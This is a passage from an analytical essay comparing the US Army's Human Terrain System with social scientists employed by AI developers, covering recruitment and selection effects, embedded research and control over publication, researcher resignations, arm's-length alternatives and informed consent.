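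Sims does not accept this as an excuse. He thinks the job required regional knowledge, fieldwork experience, physical fitness and a temperament suited to a small team under stress, and that a recruiter could easily have tested the first three. BAE still sent people who were unfit or had never done fieldwork. HTS managers could not vet or reject recruits until they arrived at Fort Leavenworth for training, when teams were already waiting to be filled. The pressure grew in 2007, when the United States sent extra troops to Iraq and BAE turned to subcontractors to keep up. Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, generally defends HTS, but he calls BAE's conduct unacceptable and repeats the charge that it was merely supplying "warm bodies".

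In 2008 HTS and its parent command brought in PDRI, a consultancy, to review the hiring. PDRI tried out a structured interview on people already in training. Some trainees in every type of job gave answers suggesting that they could not work well with others in difficult situations, and several seemed likely to have trouble with people from other cultures, even though the programme was meant to explain other cultures to soldiers. Subcontractors told PDRI that they often did not know what BAE was looking for, but BAE gave its HTS managers one of its annual Chairman's Awards that same year.

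The journal *Nature* cautiously welcomed HTS in July 2008 but called for its closure that December. One reason was that the program screened applicants poorly, according to *Social Scientists and the Human Terrain System (HTS) Project*, a case study for teaching ethics from the Online Ethics Center.

At least one subcontractor, the technology company Alion, did better. One of its recruiters explained the risks and the controversy to a candidate and passed on the names of people already in the programme. The candidate joined "fairly well informed". Others did not learn what the work involved until much later. One social scientist who started training in April 2009 first read a team's report after classes had finished.

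It is hard to say how many teams failed because of bad hiring, since the estimates are unreliable. Zacharias said he could name more failures than successes. Sims calls this anecdotal, but soon afterwards he cites an "empirically observed" ratio of five functioning teams to one that did not function, without saying who counted. He also blames this ratio on unsuitable recruits, which would make more sense if most of the teams had failed, so he may have reversed the numbers.

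### Pay, departures and motives

Before 2009, a deployed team member typically earned between $250,000 and $400,000 a year. Green thinks these salaries attracted few serious academics and many people who were mainly "interested in cashing in". Davies replies that critics exaggerate the issue. Federal rules required extra pay for danger and hardship, people on a small base routinely worked 14 hours a day, and a State Department official in Iraq earned about $250,000 on similar terms. Both can be right, since a salary that follows the rules may still attract people who mainly want the money.

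A change in the law then tested how much the money mattered. From January 2009, a new agreement between the United States and Iraq made American contractors subject to Iraqi courts. HTS told its team members, nearly all of them contractors, to become government employees by 31 May or come home. The usual salary fell to between $180,000 and $300,000, and staff lost contractors' tax advantages.

Estimates of how many people left vary widely. The Center for Naval Analyses, which carried out the assessment Congress had ordered, put the loss at 30 per cent of team personnel, and Green puts it at over a third of the deployed workforce. HTS told Congress that 256 people, or 89 per cent, had made the change between April 2009 and January 2010. Sims suggests that many of those who left had gone before April, so HTS never counted them. The estimates may also cover different groups. HTS's figures imply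 a total of about 288 people, but Green says that only 150 team members had to make the change, so HTS may have included support staff or new recruits.

Sims takes the departures as a sign that pay had motivated many of the contractors, and suggests that those who stayed had more altruistic reasons. The departures are weak evidence about motives, because some of those who left did not qualify for the government posts, and those who stayed still earned far more than most academics.

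The recruits Sims interviewed gave other motives. Ryan Evans, who had just finished a master's degree, said he had spent his career writing about what other people did and wanted to experience conflict and contribute. Another social scientist, who had been a peace fellow, wanted to see conflict at first hand. Nicholas Krohley, who worked in Baghdad in 2008, said he was there to help win a war and felt comfortable that his research had been ethical. None of this is disreputable, but the accounts come from people who had already decided that a scholar could properly join an army at war and who were willing to talk to a researcher about it afterwards.

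### Green's case for a turnaround

Most published criticism of HTS staff describes the years before 2010, and Green argues that critics missed the changes that followed. In June 2010 an Army colonel took over as director and approved new rules on hiring, pay, travel and discipline. Contract recruiters still found candidates, but the government now checked each candidate's qualifications, and candidates had to attend a training class before becoming employees. Staff who wanted a second deployment usually had to reapply. HTS dismissed 18 people over five years, a high rate for the federal government.

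The proportion of recruits who dropped out of training fell by 61 per cent between 2009 and 2013. Team leaders' average pay fell from around $400,000 in 2008 to around $200,000 in 2014, yet almost all the commanders who answered internal surveys that year found the teams' work relevant. Green concludes that the high salaries had done more harm than good.

He worked in the department whose success he describes, so he has an interest in the story. He also concedes that no reliable figures from 2008 exist to compare with the later surveys. A lower dropout rate in training could reflect better recruits or more lenient trainers. But the Army Audit Agency judged the management favourably in 2014, and a programme that began to interview people and check their timesheets may well have ended up with better staff.

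None of the reforms Green describes concerns research ethics. HTS could become much better at hiring competent and honest people without hiring anyone more likely to question the work.

### Who stayed away

A **selection effect** occurs when the way people join a group makes them differ from the pool they came from. It can change the moral outlook of a workforce even if the employer never asks anyone about their moral views.

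In a hypothetical pool of 200 suitably trained scholars, half would refuse to give soldiers information that might help them find a particular person. Their professional association then condemns the programme, as the American Anthropological Association did with HTS in October 2007. The scholars who already had doubts are the most likely to listen, so 80 of the 100 refusers stay away, along with 40 of the other 100. That leaves 80 applicants, 20 of them refusers, so the refusers' share has fallen from half to a quarter.

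Now suppose the programme has to fill 160 posts quickly. It hires all 80 applicants, raises the pay and finds another 80 people who come mainly for the money, eight of whom would refuse. There are now 28 refusers among the 160, or fewer than one per team of five, so a refuser is likely to be alone when objecting. The original pool would have supplied two or three per team. These numbers are invented, but the share of refusers falls whenever people with strong scruples are more likely than others to stay away.

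Secrecy has a similar effect. A scholar who insists on knowing how a commander will use the findings may turn down a job whose details are secret, while a less demanding scholar accepts it. HTS was fairly open with journalists in its early years, but Green says it became more closed after 2010, just as its management was improving.

Condemnation of HTS varied by discipline. The Online Ethics Center records no significant debate about the program in the professional associations for political science or psychology. When anthropologists stayed away, BAE could therefore recruit graduates in subjects where joining carried less stigma. Many recruits had also only recently left university, which put them in a poor position to contradict senior officers.

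In 2009 a commission of the American Anthropological Association advised the association to stress to job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, according to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*. If that advice worked, it also kept the anthropologists who took ethics most seriously out of debates within the programme.

Staff complaints fit this account. CounterPunch's *Congress Rewards Failure, Puts Personnel in Harms Way* (2009) described insiders as both the programme's most vocal critics and strong supporters of its concept. They complained about recruitment, training and performance in the field. Green recalls that many staff took grievances to inspectors and elected representatives, and that the reformers had to clear a backlog of more than 80 pay complaints.

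The evidence for a selection effect is still indirect. No survey seems to have compared the scholars who stayed away with those who joined, and Clark's career shows that HTS recruited some people with firm ethical views.

### What AI developers look for

AI developers do not publish comparable records of their hiring, so the best evidence is their job advertisements. Four advertisements are for work close to research on persuasion and vulnerability: Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026) and *Policy Manager, Harmful Persuasion*; Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist* (closed November 2025); and the AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant* (2026), a six-month post on its Human Influence team.

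| Employer and role | Annual pay | Main requirements | Asks for knowledge of research ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, societal impacts researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | Technical background and experience with machine learning | No |
| Anthropic, harmful persuasion policy manager | $245,000–$330,000 | Five years of policy work on subjects such as elections, fraud or misinformation | No |
| Google DeepMind, senior psychologist | $174,000–$258,000, plus bonus and shares | Doctorate in psychology or a related field, research and industry experience | Yes |
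| AISI, research assistant | £65,000–£75,000 | Degree, experience of human experiments, coding and advanced statistics | No |

The Anthropic researcher would study how people use the company's Claude models and help change the models in response. Past experience researching societal impacts is "a plus but not required". The policy manager would write rules against manipulation and fraud and oversee tests of how well a model can persuade by deception, yet knowledge of persuasion theory is only preferred. Google DeepMind's psychologist would write guidelines on how models should treat people, especially children, and must understand the ethics of psychological research.

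OpenAI also tends to put technical skill first. Its Personality and Model Behavior team studies emotional intelligence and how to make ChatGPT feel tailored to each user, but in its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement OpenAI asks for strong machine learning engineers. In a related advertisement, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, it lists a background in behavioural science as a preference. The company does seek cognitive and behavioural scientists for *Research Scientist, Learning & Cognitive Outcomes*, but it warns them that this is not a traditional academic role aimed mainly at publication, and asks for people who can make "pragmatic scientific tradeoffs".

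DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026) accepts doctorates from the widest range of disciplines, including politics, sociology, philosophy, economics and law. It also requires two years of experience in machine learning or AI research, which few sociologists have. Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist AI Psychology Safety* mentions sociologists in its title, but the doctorates it lists are in psychology, human-computer interaction and cognitive science, and neither posting lists anthropology.

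Fieldwork matters little in these advertisements. Google accepts field studies as experience for one behavioural research post, but it lists them with randomised trials as a way to measure outcomes, which is very different from living among the people one studies.

The emphasis on technical skill is reasonable, because an ethnographer who cannot code would struggle with an experiment involving 50,000 conversations. But each discipline teaches its students to worry about different things. Experimental psychologists learn to protect the people who take part in a study. Anthropologists also learn to ask how the findings will affect the community they describe, most of whose members never met the researcher. In persuasion research, that community is everyone who later talks to the model, and a team of experimenters may have nobody trained to consider the effects on them.

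Job advertisements do not show whom a developer hired, or whether it asks about ethics in interviews or teaches it to new staff. Outsiders would learn more from the number of social scientists each developer employs, their disciplines, how many leave and why candidates turn down offers. Investigators eventually obtained some of this information about HTS, but AI developers have no obligation to publish it.

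### Does careful hiring remove the selection effect?

AI developers can be far more selective than HTS was. Anthropic says it may start societal impacts researchers on six-month residencies and keep those who do well. In July 2026 it advertised a job at $285,000 a year for a scientist to study its own recruiting (*People Research Scientist, Recruiting*, 2026). A company that hires this carefully is unlikely to repeat BAE's mistakes.

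However, an employer can choose only from the people who apply. In the imagined example, 20 of the 80 applicants were refusers. If ability is unrelated to scruples and the employer hires the best eight applicants, it will on average hire two refusers, which is still a quarter. Being selective changes their share only if the employer also selects for something connected with their scruples.

Asking for commitment to the company's mission may discourage applicants who object to the research. On the application form for the harmful persuasion post, Anthropic asks why the candidate wants to work there and says that it values this answer highly. In another advertisement, it asks for people "motivated by Anthropic's mission to develop safe AI". The societal impacts researcher should be "able to take direction" and should not arrive with "a fixed agenda". Most employers want colleagues like this.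 But a psychologist who believes that no company should measure how to change people's minds would find the question about motivation hard to answer, and probably wouldn't apply.

When the mission is safety, hiring people who believe in it can also make objections more likely. Someone who took the job to prevent harm may object sooner than someone who took it for the salary, and some researchers have resigned from AI developers over what they were allowed to publish. These recruits are likely to protest when a company departs from its stated aims, but less likely to dispute the aims themselves. They may resemble the HTS insiders who attacked the management but believed in the concept.

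Researchers who want more distance from a developer can work for AISI, which promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". The highest salary on its scale, £145,000, is worth less than the lowest salary in either of the Anthropic advertisements. Some researchers will accept lower pay, but the difference gives developers first choice of many others who could have studied their products from outside.

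## Embedding and divided loyalty

A researcher who joins an AI developer instead of studying its products from a university gives up some control over the work, as HTS's scholars did when they joined a brigade. The researcher gains access and perhaps influence, but now has an employer with an interest in the findings, which may conflict with the interests of the people in the study.

### Four ways to work for a client

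**Embedding** means doing research as a member of the organisation that will act on the results. Suppose a hospital wants to know why so many patients miss their appointments. It could add a sociologist to its staff, pay one for a few days' advice, commission a study from a research firm, or fund a university project. We can tell these arrangements apart by asking three questions.

| Arrangement | Who sets the question? | Who owns the data? | Who may publish? |
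|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The employer | The employer | The researcher, if the employer approves |
| Consulting | The client | Each side keeps what it brought | The consultant, but not about the client's affairs |
| Contract research | Both sides, in writing | Usually the client | Whoever the contract names, often after the client's review |
| Grant-funded research | The researcher, within the funder's theme | The researcher or university | The researcher |

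These terms are typical, but a generous employer may let its staff study what they like and publish all of it. The three tests concern what a researcher can insist on when the employer objects. If patients stay away because the receptionists are rude, the grant-holder can publish that finding without the permission the staff sociologist would need.

**Divided loyalty** means owing duties both to an employer and to the people studied. HTS sent out its first teams without a rule on what to report and what to keep private. Company doctors, who owe duties to both the firm and its workers, usually have such a rule. If a lorry driver mentions at a check-up that he has begun to faint, the doctor tells the firm whether he is fit to drive but keeps the diagnosis private, so a driver who knows the rule can decide what to say.

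### Working for the brigade commander

HTS met all three tests for embedding. Teams worked under the brigade commander's authority, and Zok Pavlovic, a social scientist who served in Afghanistan, described the military to Sims as "the customer". Recruits practised for this in Weston Resolve, an exercise in which they did mock fieldwork in Missouri and briefed retired officers who played the brigade staff. They had a few minutes to address the list of things a commander needs to know before making a decision. Jennifer Clark recalled that most items on the list concerned the use of force. The instructors wanted teams to read between the lines and steer the commander towards other options, but Clark's team wanted information for choosing targets, and she was the only anthropologist there to object.

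Researchers had less control over their data than it seemed. Montgomery McFate maintained that they could code their notes and keep informants' names from commanders, but their findings went into shared military systems. Robert Albro, an anthropologist who served on the AAA's commission on security work, worried that once a report was on the military's secret network, anyone with access could use it for any purpose. A former team member thought this worry hypocritical, because academics forget how many people can obtain their research material through freedom of information requests. That is a fair point about academics, but those requests come one at a time and officials can refuse them, while a brigade already had its team's reports.

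Teams also depended on the brigade for transport, because they could reach local people only with a military convoy, and officers gave seats to those whose work they valued. One social scientist who served with the Marines called this a catch-22, since a team needed transport to do useful work but had to prove itself useful to get it. Another put the Marines' requirements into the team's first survey questions. Clark traded what she learned about a local hospital system for places on later convoys. None of this was improper, and the hospital study may have helped patients. But depending on officers for transport gave teams a reason to study what those officers wanted to know, even if nobody ordered them to.

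### From information to intelligence

In mid-2008, HTS's managers still let each brigade decide where its team would sit. Sims sees two possibilities. A team placed with the intelligence staff would have the officers' attention, but its work would come to resemble the reports they already received. A team that worked apart could do proper social science, with hypotheses, methods and caveats, but nobody in the brigade might use it. In late 2008 the managers chose a third place, the "non-lethal effects" cell, which mostly handled civil affairs and psychological operations.

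McFate told trainees that HTS was not an intelligence programme and that teams should not collect information for lethal targeting. The journalist Nathan Hodge argued that HTS was an intelligence asset, because teams worked for a commander who could use any information to improve targeting, and because they shared space with intelligence staff. Sims calls this "demonstrably false". He replies that most of what teams learned was useless for targeting, and that the move to the effects cell answered the point about shared space. He is right that a report on wheat prices would not help a patrol find anyone. But teams still worked for the same commander after the move, and the commander could still read their reports.

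In military usage, intelligence is roughly information that someone has analysed in order to plan or decide something, so whether a finding counts as intelligence depends on its reader as much as on the researcher. Pavlovic accepted this, saying that "everything is intelligence," depending on who analyses it and why. But he also maintained that his unit had *gathered* information without *collecting* it. Sims compares collecting to cutting down a tree for firewood, and gathering to picking up fallen branches. The difference matters to the people the information comes from, but information obtained either way can be used as intelligence.

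The distinction did not last. Price (2017) points out in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* that HTS had reported to the intelligence staff of the Army's training command. Colonel Sharon Hamilton, who took over the programme in 2010, had been that staff's deputy head, and in 2011 she stated that HTS was an intelligence asset. By then the teams had long exchanged material with intelligence staff, and the Army was tired of the programme's odd place in its structure and wanted it to fit an existing category. A former senior member told Sims that HTS abandoned many of its social science methods when it accepted a "military, bureaucratic version" of intelligence.

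Price is sympathetic to HTS and wanted the Army to preserve what had worked, but he describes the drawbacks of this change. HTS restricted almost everything it wrote to official use and classified much of it as secret. McFate and Fondacaro had hoped to share unclassified work with universities, but the secrecy made that almost impossible. It also kept the reports from many local officials and aid organisations, who might have corrected mistakes in them.

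The new label at least made the job clearer to staff. But someone who had joined in 2008 on McFate's assurance and stayed was working for an intelligence asset by 2011. Embedded researchers always run this risk, because their employer can redefine the work after they have agreed to do it.

### Selling the programme

The managers were also loyal to the survival of HTS itself. The Center for Naval Analyses found that they put most of their effort into "selling the Project" at the expense of leadership and management.

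HTS's Program Development Team visited teams in the field to find out what was going wrong. Its reports were useful and covered everything from zips that failed in the Iraqi sand to emerging ethical problems. But one member told Sims that the team's job was mostly to provide "forms of justification for HTS to exist". It collected brigades' accounts of how HTS had performed and took them to Congress. A unit that must both find a programme's faults and win its funding has a strong reason to find only minor ones.

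Price has a better argument for HTS's value. In four studies, commanders said that the teams had reduced the use of force and made counterinsurgency plans more creative. A 2008 West Point study found that officers appreciated the outside view, and that some team members earned enough trust to become special advisers. A university researcher on a grant would not have been there to advise them. Commanders could judge whether a briefing was useful to them, but they could not speak for the Afghans and Iraqis the teams had interviewed.

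### The bomb on the road

In one training class, HTS recruits discussed what to do with information that could save American lives but would endanger its source. They were also asked whether they would tell the unit if they knew where a roadside bomb was. Some said no, which horrified classmates, who felt that this answer put them in danger. A former team member who described the debate to Sims was reminded of Mike Wallace, an American television reporter who said in 1987 that he would cover an enemy ambush of American soldiers without warning them.

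Suppose the source is a farmer, and only he and the bombers know about the bomb. If the researcher keeps quiet, the bomb may kill soldiers or the next family to drive past. But if the researcher warns the patrol and it suddenly avoids that road, the bombers will wonder whether the farmer talked.

A university anthropologist living in the same village would also have good reason to warn the patrol. Many professions let their members break a confidence to prevent an imminent death, so a researcher who gives the warning hasn't simply taken the Army's side. Embedding matters more after the warning, when the commander will reasonably want to know how the farmer found out, who planted the bomb and where the farmer lives. The university anthropologist can refuse to say anything else, but refusing is harder for the embedded researcher, who works for the commander and relies on the soldiers for protection.

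An embedded researcher may also be able to protect the farmer better. A commander who trusts the researcher could have soldiers "discover" the bomb during a routine search, so the bombers wouldn't learn that the farmer had told anyone. But this protection depends on the commander, and the farmer has no say in what the commander does. A rule like the company doctor's would help the farmer if he heard it before he spoke.

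Researchers at AI developers seldom face anything so urgent. One of them might find, in the company's records of conversations, that people who have just lost their jobs are far more likely to follow a chatbot's financial advice without checking it. Publishing the finding would warn users and regulators, but it would also embarrass the company and tell fraudsters whom to target. The company might then ask the researcher to wait until engineers have a remedy. Because no one's life is in immediate danger, waiting always seems reasonable, and the exception for emergencies never clearly applies.

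### Research teams inside AI developers

Social scientists employed by an AI developer are in much the same position on the three tests as those who worked for HTS. The company decides which projects to fund, holds the records of what users say and approves papers before they are published. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

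Company approval of research papers is easier to defend when a paper could reveal trade secrets or private conversations than when its findings are merely unwelcome. In 2026 Jasmine Sun reported in *The New York Times* that Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had joined OpenAI in 2024, had stopped or sidelined several of the company's studies. The political scientist Kyle Saunders discusses these studies in *AI Politics 13*. They covered subjects including a gender gap in who uses ChatGPT, long-run economic forecasts and the way ChatGPT steers users' career decisions. The career study was research on influence, and its subjects would have included young people making choices that are hard to reverse.

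The claim rests on anonymous sources. Lehane, speaking on the record, did not deny that some research had lost priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. Sun's sources said more bluntly that OpenAI would not publish on a problem until it had a solution. Computer security researchers who find a flaw also customarily tell the manufacturer first, but they usually set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes, which an employee who needs the company's approval cannot do.

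Anthropic has been more willing to publish unfavourable findings about its own product. Saunders mentions a paper on people who let Claude make personal decisions for them and regretted it, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used the company's coding agent finished little faster and understood their work less well. Anthropic also published a study of how its agent swayed professional analysts. Saunders adds that the company's brand rests partly on publishing such results, which gives it a commercial reason to do so but doesn't make the findings less useful. However, outsiders can count only the papers a company releases, and Anthropic's researchers have no more right to publish than OpenAI's.

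### Resignations and dismissals

An embedded researcher who loses an argument about publication can leave. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. He told colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and informally promoting the company, according to *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026), TechBriefly's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Miles Brundage gave milder reasons for his departure in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024). He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

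Others objected to how a company might use what it knew about people. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a week of public departures from leading AI companies. The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that month, as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on this record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig worried about the company's incentives in later years, which a promise about present practice cannot remove.

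In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. The company could have approved that many studies and still suppressed what some of them found.

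Some departures are weaker evidence of censorship than they seem. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, moved to Anthropic, but people change jobs for many reasons. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he considered unsafe development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which is a different complaint from censorship.

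On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both the company's account and the researchers'. Korbak said that OpenAI had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that the company had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

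Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the shared material. A company must be able to protect secrets, and an employee who works with an outside investigator must be able to speak freely. The three researchers said they feared the affair had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

AI researchers have much more leverage over their employers than HTS staff had over brigade commanders. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how top scientists, whom companies struggle to replace, have changed their employers' policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised, and OpenAI came to support state laws on transparency and auditing. When Coxon left Anthropic, several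 colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns.

The scientists who can influence an AI company by threatening to leave are the ones who build its models, and some have been offered hundreds of millions of dollars to change employers. A psychologist who studies vulnerable users is much easier to replace. A researcher who resigns also leaves the data behind, so the public hears that something is wrong but often cannot see the evidence.

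### Independence by permission

Academics have tried to get inside access without becoming employees. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside researchers study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 more academics (Tech Policy Press, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its plans in advance and publish in open-access journals, and that users would take part only with their explicit consent. The company paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from Facebook and had the final say over how to design the studies and interpret the results.

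They could therefore run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. They paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram temporarily and gave others a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. In a later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the team reported removing political advertisements from users' feeds, including those of 25,925 people on Instagram, for six weeks before the election. It found no detectable effect on turnout or people's views of the candidates.

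Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. In a commentary for *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission", a phrase he explained in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

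The academics never held the raw data. They checked the code and watched on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also did not let the academics invent new features to test, so they could study the effect of removing parts of Facebook but not of improving it.

The academics also had to know what data to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, an academic said it was a pity they hadn't had that data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, since another team was already working with a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had concealed this or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer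 information.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing first the papers they expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to complete, and the academics agreed, so there may have been no ulterior motive. But when the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division. The academics had kept the right to publish, but Meta could always reach a larger audience with its own account of the findings. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* notes that some of the academics disagreed with the company's account. *Science* also objected to it.

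In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also showed in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, and that the changes overlapped with the experiment on feeds. The experiment was therefore partly making its comparison with a version of Facebook that had unusually strong measures against misinformation. The experimenters had acknowledged that a different algorithm might give different results, but only Meta could choose which one ran.

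Because the academics refused Meta's money, they needed other funds for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubts that scholars in many countries could afford that.

OpenAI has adopted looser versions of the same idea for economics. It embeds professors in its team part-time as economists in residence. They keep their university posts, which makes it easier for them to leave. OpenAI also hosts graduate students as visiting researchers and supports outside projects through its Economic Research Exchange. It describes the outside projects as independent, but they would meet Wagner's standard only if the researchers had a right to the data and to publish that the company could not withdraw.

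### Research at arm's length

In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, started an alternative to HTS called the Minerva Research Initiative, which gave universities grants for unclassified social science on subjects such as terrorism and political instability. The Pentagon published a list of topics, and scholars proposed projects and owned and published their findings. The AAA still objected that military funding would distort the choice of subjects, and asked that civilian agencies run the scheme. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, judged one round of proposals.

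Minerva protected researchers' findings better than HTS did, since the funder could not withdraw a finished study, but it gave researchers far less access. Grant-holders did not ride in convoys or sit in planning meetings, and no officer had to read their articles. The grants also did not protect the research programme itself. In March 2025 the Pentagon cancelled its social science portfolio, including Minerva. It ended 91 studies, on subjects such as migration and the effects of climate change, and expected to save $30 million in the first year.

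Federally funded research centres are closer to their clients. These private nonprofits work for a government department over many years and are required to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. In return, they see confidential material that an ordinary contractor would not. The Center for Naval Analyses, whose staff wrote the blunt assessment of HTS's management, runs one for the Navy. Its researchers had less reason to soften their criticism because they did not work for HTS and Congress had demanded the study. The weakness of such centres is that most of their money comes from a single sponsor, which also decides how much of their work the public sees. No AI developer has a comparable body with regular access to its users' conversations.

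AISI operates at arm's length from the companies, but it is part of the state. Its researchers choose their own questions about AI persuasion, recruit their own participants and publish many of the results without asking a developer. However, they study people who have agreed to join an experiment, while the developers hold records of what hundreds of millions of users do. AISI also relies largely on the companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models. It answers to ministers, and in February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. When AISI passes its findings to national security agencies, its staff are by definition embedded, because they are members of the government that will act on those findings.

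Price suggested another compromise for the military. Academics could serve as reserve officers in civil affairs units, keep their university posts and spend their summers on research in places where the Army might later be sent. They would understand the brigade without depending on it for a living. But reserve officers still have to obey orders when the Army calls them up.

Since October 2025, European law has let researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms, such as Facebook, to study risks to society. The platform may ask for changes to a request, but the regulator decides. The researchers choose their own question and publish without the company's approval, though the company still owns the data. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, and legislators designed it with social networks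 and search engines in mind, before chatbots were widely used.

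## Informed consent and ethics review

Contracts and access laws determine what scholars and companies may do with data. Informed consent separately protects the people the data describe, whom researchers should ask before studying. **Informed consent** means that people have been told about the research, understand it, agree voluntarily to take part, and can withdraw their agreement. Universities and government agencies have **institutional review boards**, committees that check that researchers obtain this consent and that must approve research on people before it begins.

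The American system of research ethics review grew out of a scandal. In 1972 newspapers reported that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed about 400 Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them or telling them what they had. Two years later Congress passed a law on research ethics. HTS did most of its research without the ethics review that this law led to, and the law doesn't require AI developers to have their research reviewed.

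### The four elements of consent

A psychologist who wants a student to take a memory test has to meet four conditions. *Disclosure* means telling the student what the test involves, who is paying for it, what the risks are and what will happen to the results. *Understanding* means that the student understands this information, which may not happen if it comes in a ten-page form written in legal English. *Voluntariness* means that the student can refuse without suffering for it, which is doubtful if the psychologist also marks the student's exams. *Freedom to withdraw* means that the student can stop partway through and, within limits, have the answers deleted.

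Deletion can conflict with privacy. Once the psychologist has destroyed the list that links names to answers, nobody can find the student's answers, either to use them against the student or to delete them.

### An interview beside an armed patrol

In 2008 a newly arrived Human Terrain Team went with a brigade commander and his bodyguards to an electrical plant in Bayji, north of Baghdad. The team wanted to learn about the Sons of Iraq, a security force that had grown out of a tribal revolt against al-Qaeda, and some of its members interviewed mid-level plant officials in a small side office. The team's research manager, who had never interviewed Iraqis before, realised his rifle was too long to use in the room, so he undid the catch on his pistol in case someone came through the door. The officials looked stunned. Sims explains that a pistol had been a status symbol of secret police officers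 under Saddam Hussein.

The team could have told these officials who was asking the questions and why, but not what would happen to their answers, because the brigade would decide that later. The officials also needed to understand that they were talking to researchers, but after seeing the pistol they had good reason to think they were dealing with intelligence officers.

Voluntariness is the hardest condition of informed consent to meet when a researcher accompanies a patrol. Soldiers can search a house, detain its owner or influence which village gets a new well, so people may answer out of fear or hope even if the researcher tells them they don't have to. Some people do want to talk, like the Afghan who shouted at a British patrol for trampling wheat. But when a villager answers politely with soldiers standing nearby, the researcher can't tell whether the villager felt free to refuse.

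The plant officials could perhaps have ended the conversation, but after the convoy left they had no practical way to find the team's report, so they could hardly have withdrawn what they had said.

The American Anthropological Association objected to HTS partly on these grounds. McFate replied, in her interviews with Sims, that besides withholding names, social scientists in the field could identify themselves and ask permission. She made an exception to withholding names for public figures the unit already knew, because she saw no point in disguising a sheikh the commander had just met.

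This is a reasonable answer on disclosure, and withholding names makes it less likely that someone will suffer for talking. But it doesn't make the interview any more voluntary. In a village of twenty households, notes that mention a teacher with a brother in Kabul may also identify the teacher without a name. And McFate was describing what researchers could do; Sims found that until at least 2010 they were free to structure their research as they wished and to record information in forms that intelligence staff could use.

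### How HTS dealt with ethics review

HTS had no ethical guidelines for its teams when it began. Its managers expected the general aim of reducing military and civilian casualties to guide them. The managers also looked at the Society for Applied Anthropology's code and the Defense Department's version of the *Common Rule*, the policy on human subjects shared by most US agencies that fund research.

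McFate, who has a law degree as well as a doctorate, told Sims that there was "a big loophole" in the regulations. Research that met certain conditions did not have to go to a review board. She considered a review "totally impractical" in the middle of a war and probably unnecessary.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2013), surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are exempt unless two conditions both hold. First, researchers record the information "in such a manner that human subjects can be identified". Second, disclosure of the answers "could reasonably place the subjects at risk of criminal or civil liability", or could damage their "financial standing, employability, or reputation". Sims gets the second condition wrong when he writes that research was exempt if disclosure could endanger the people interviewed.

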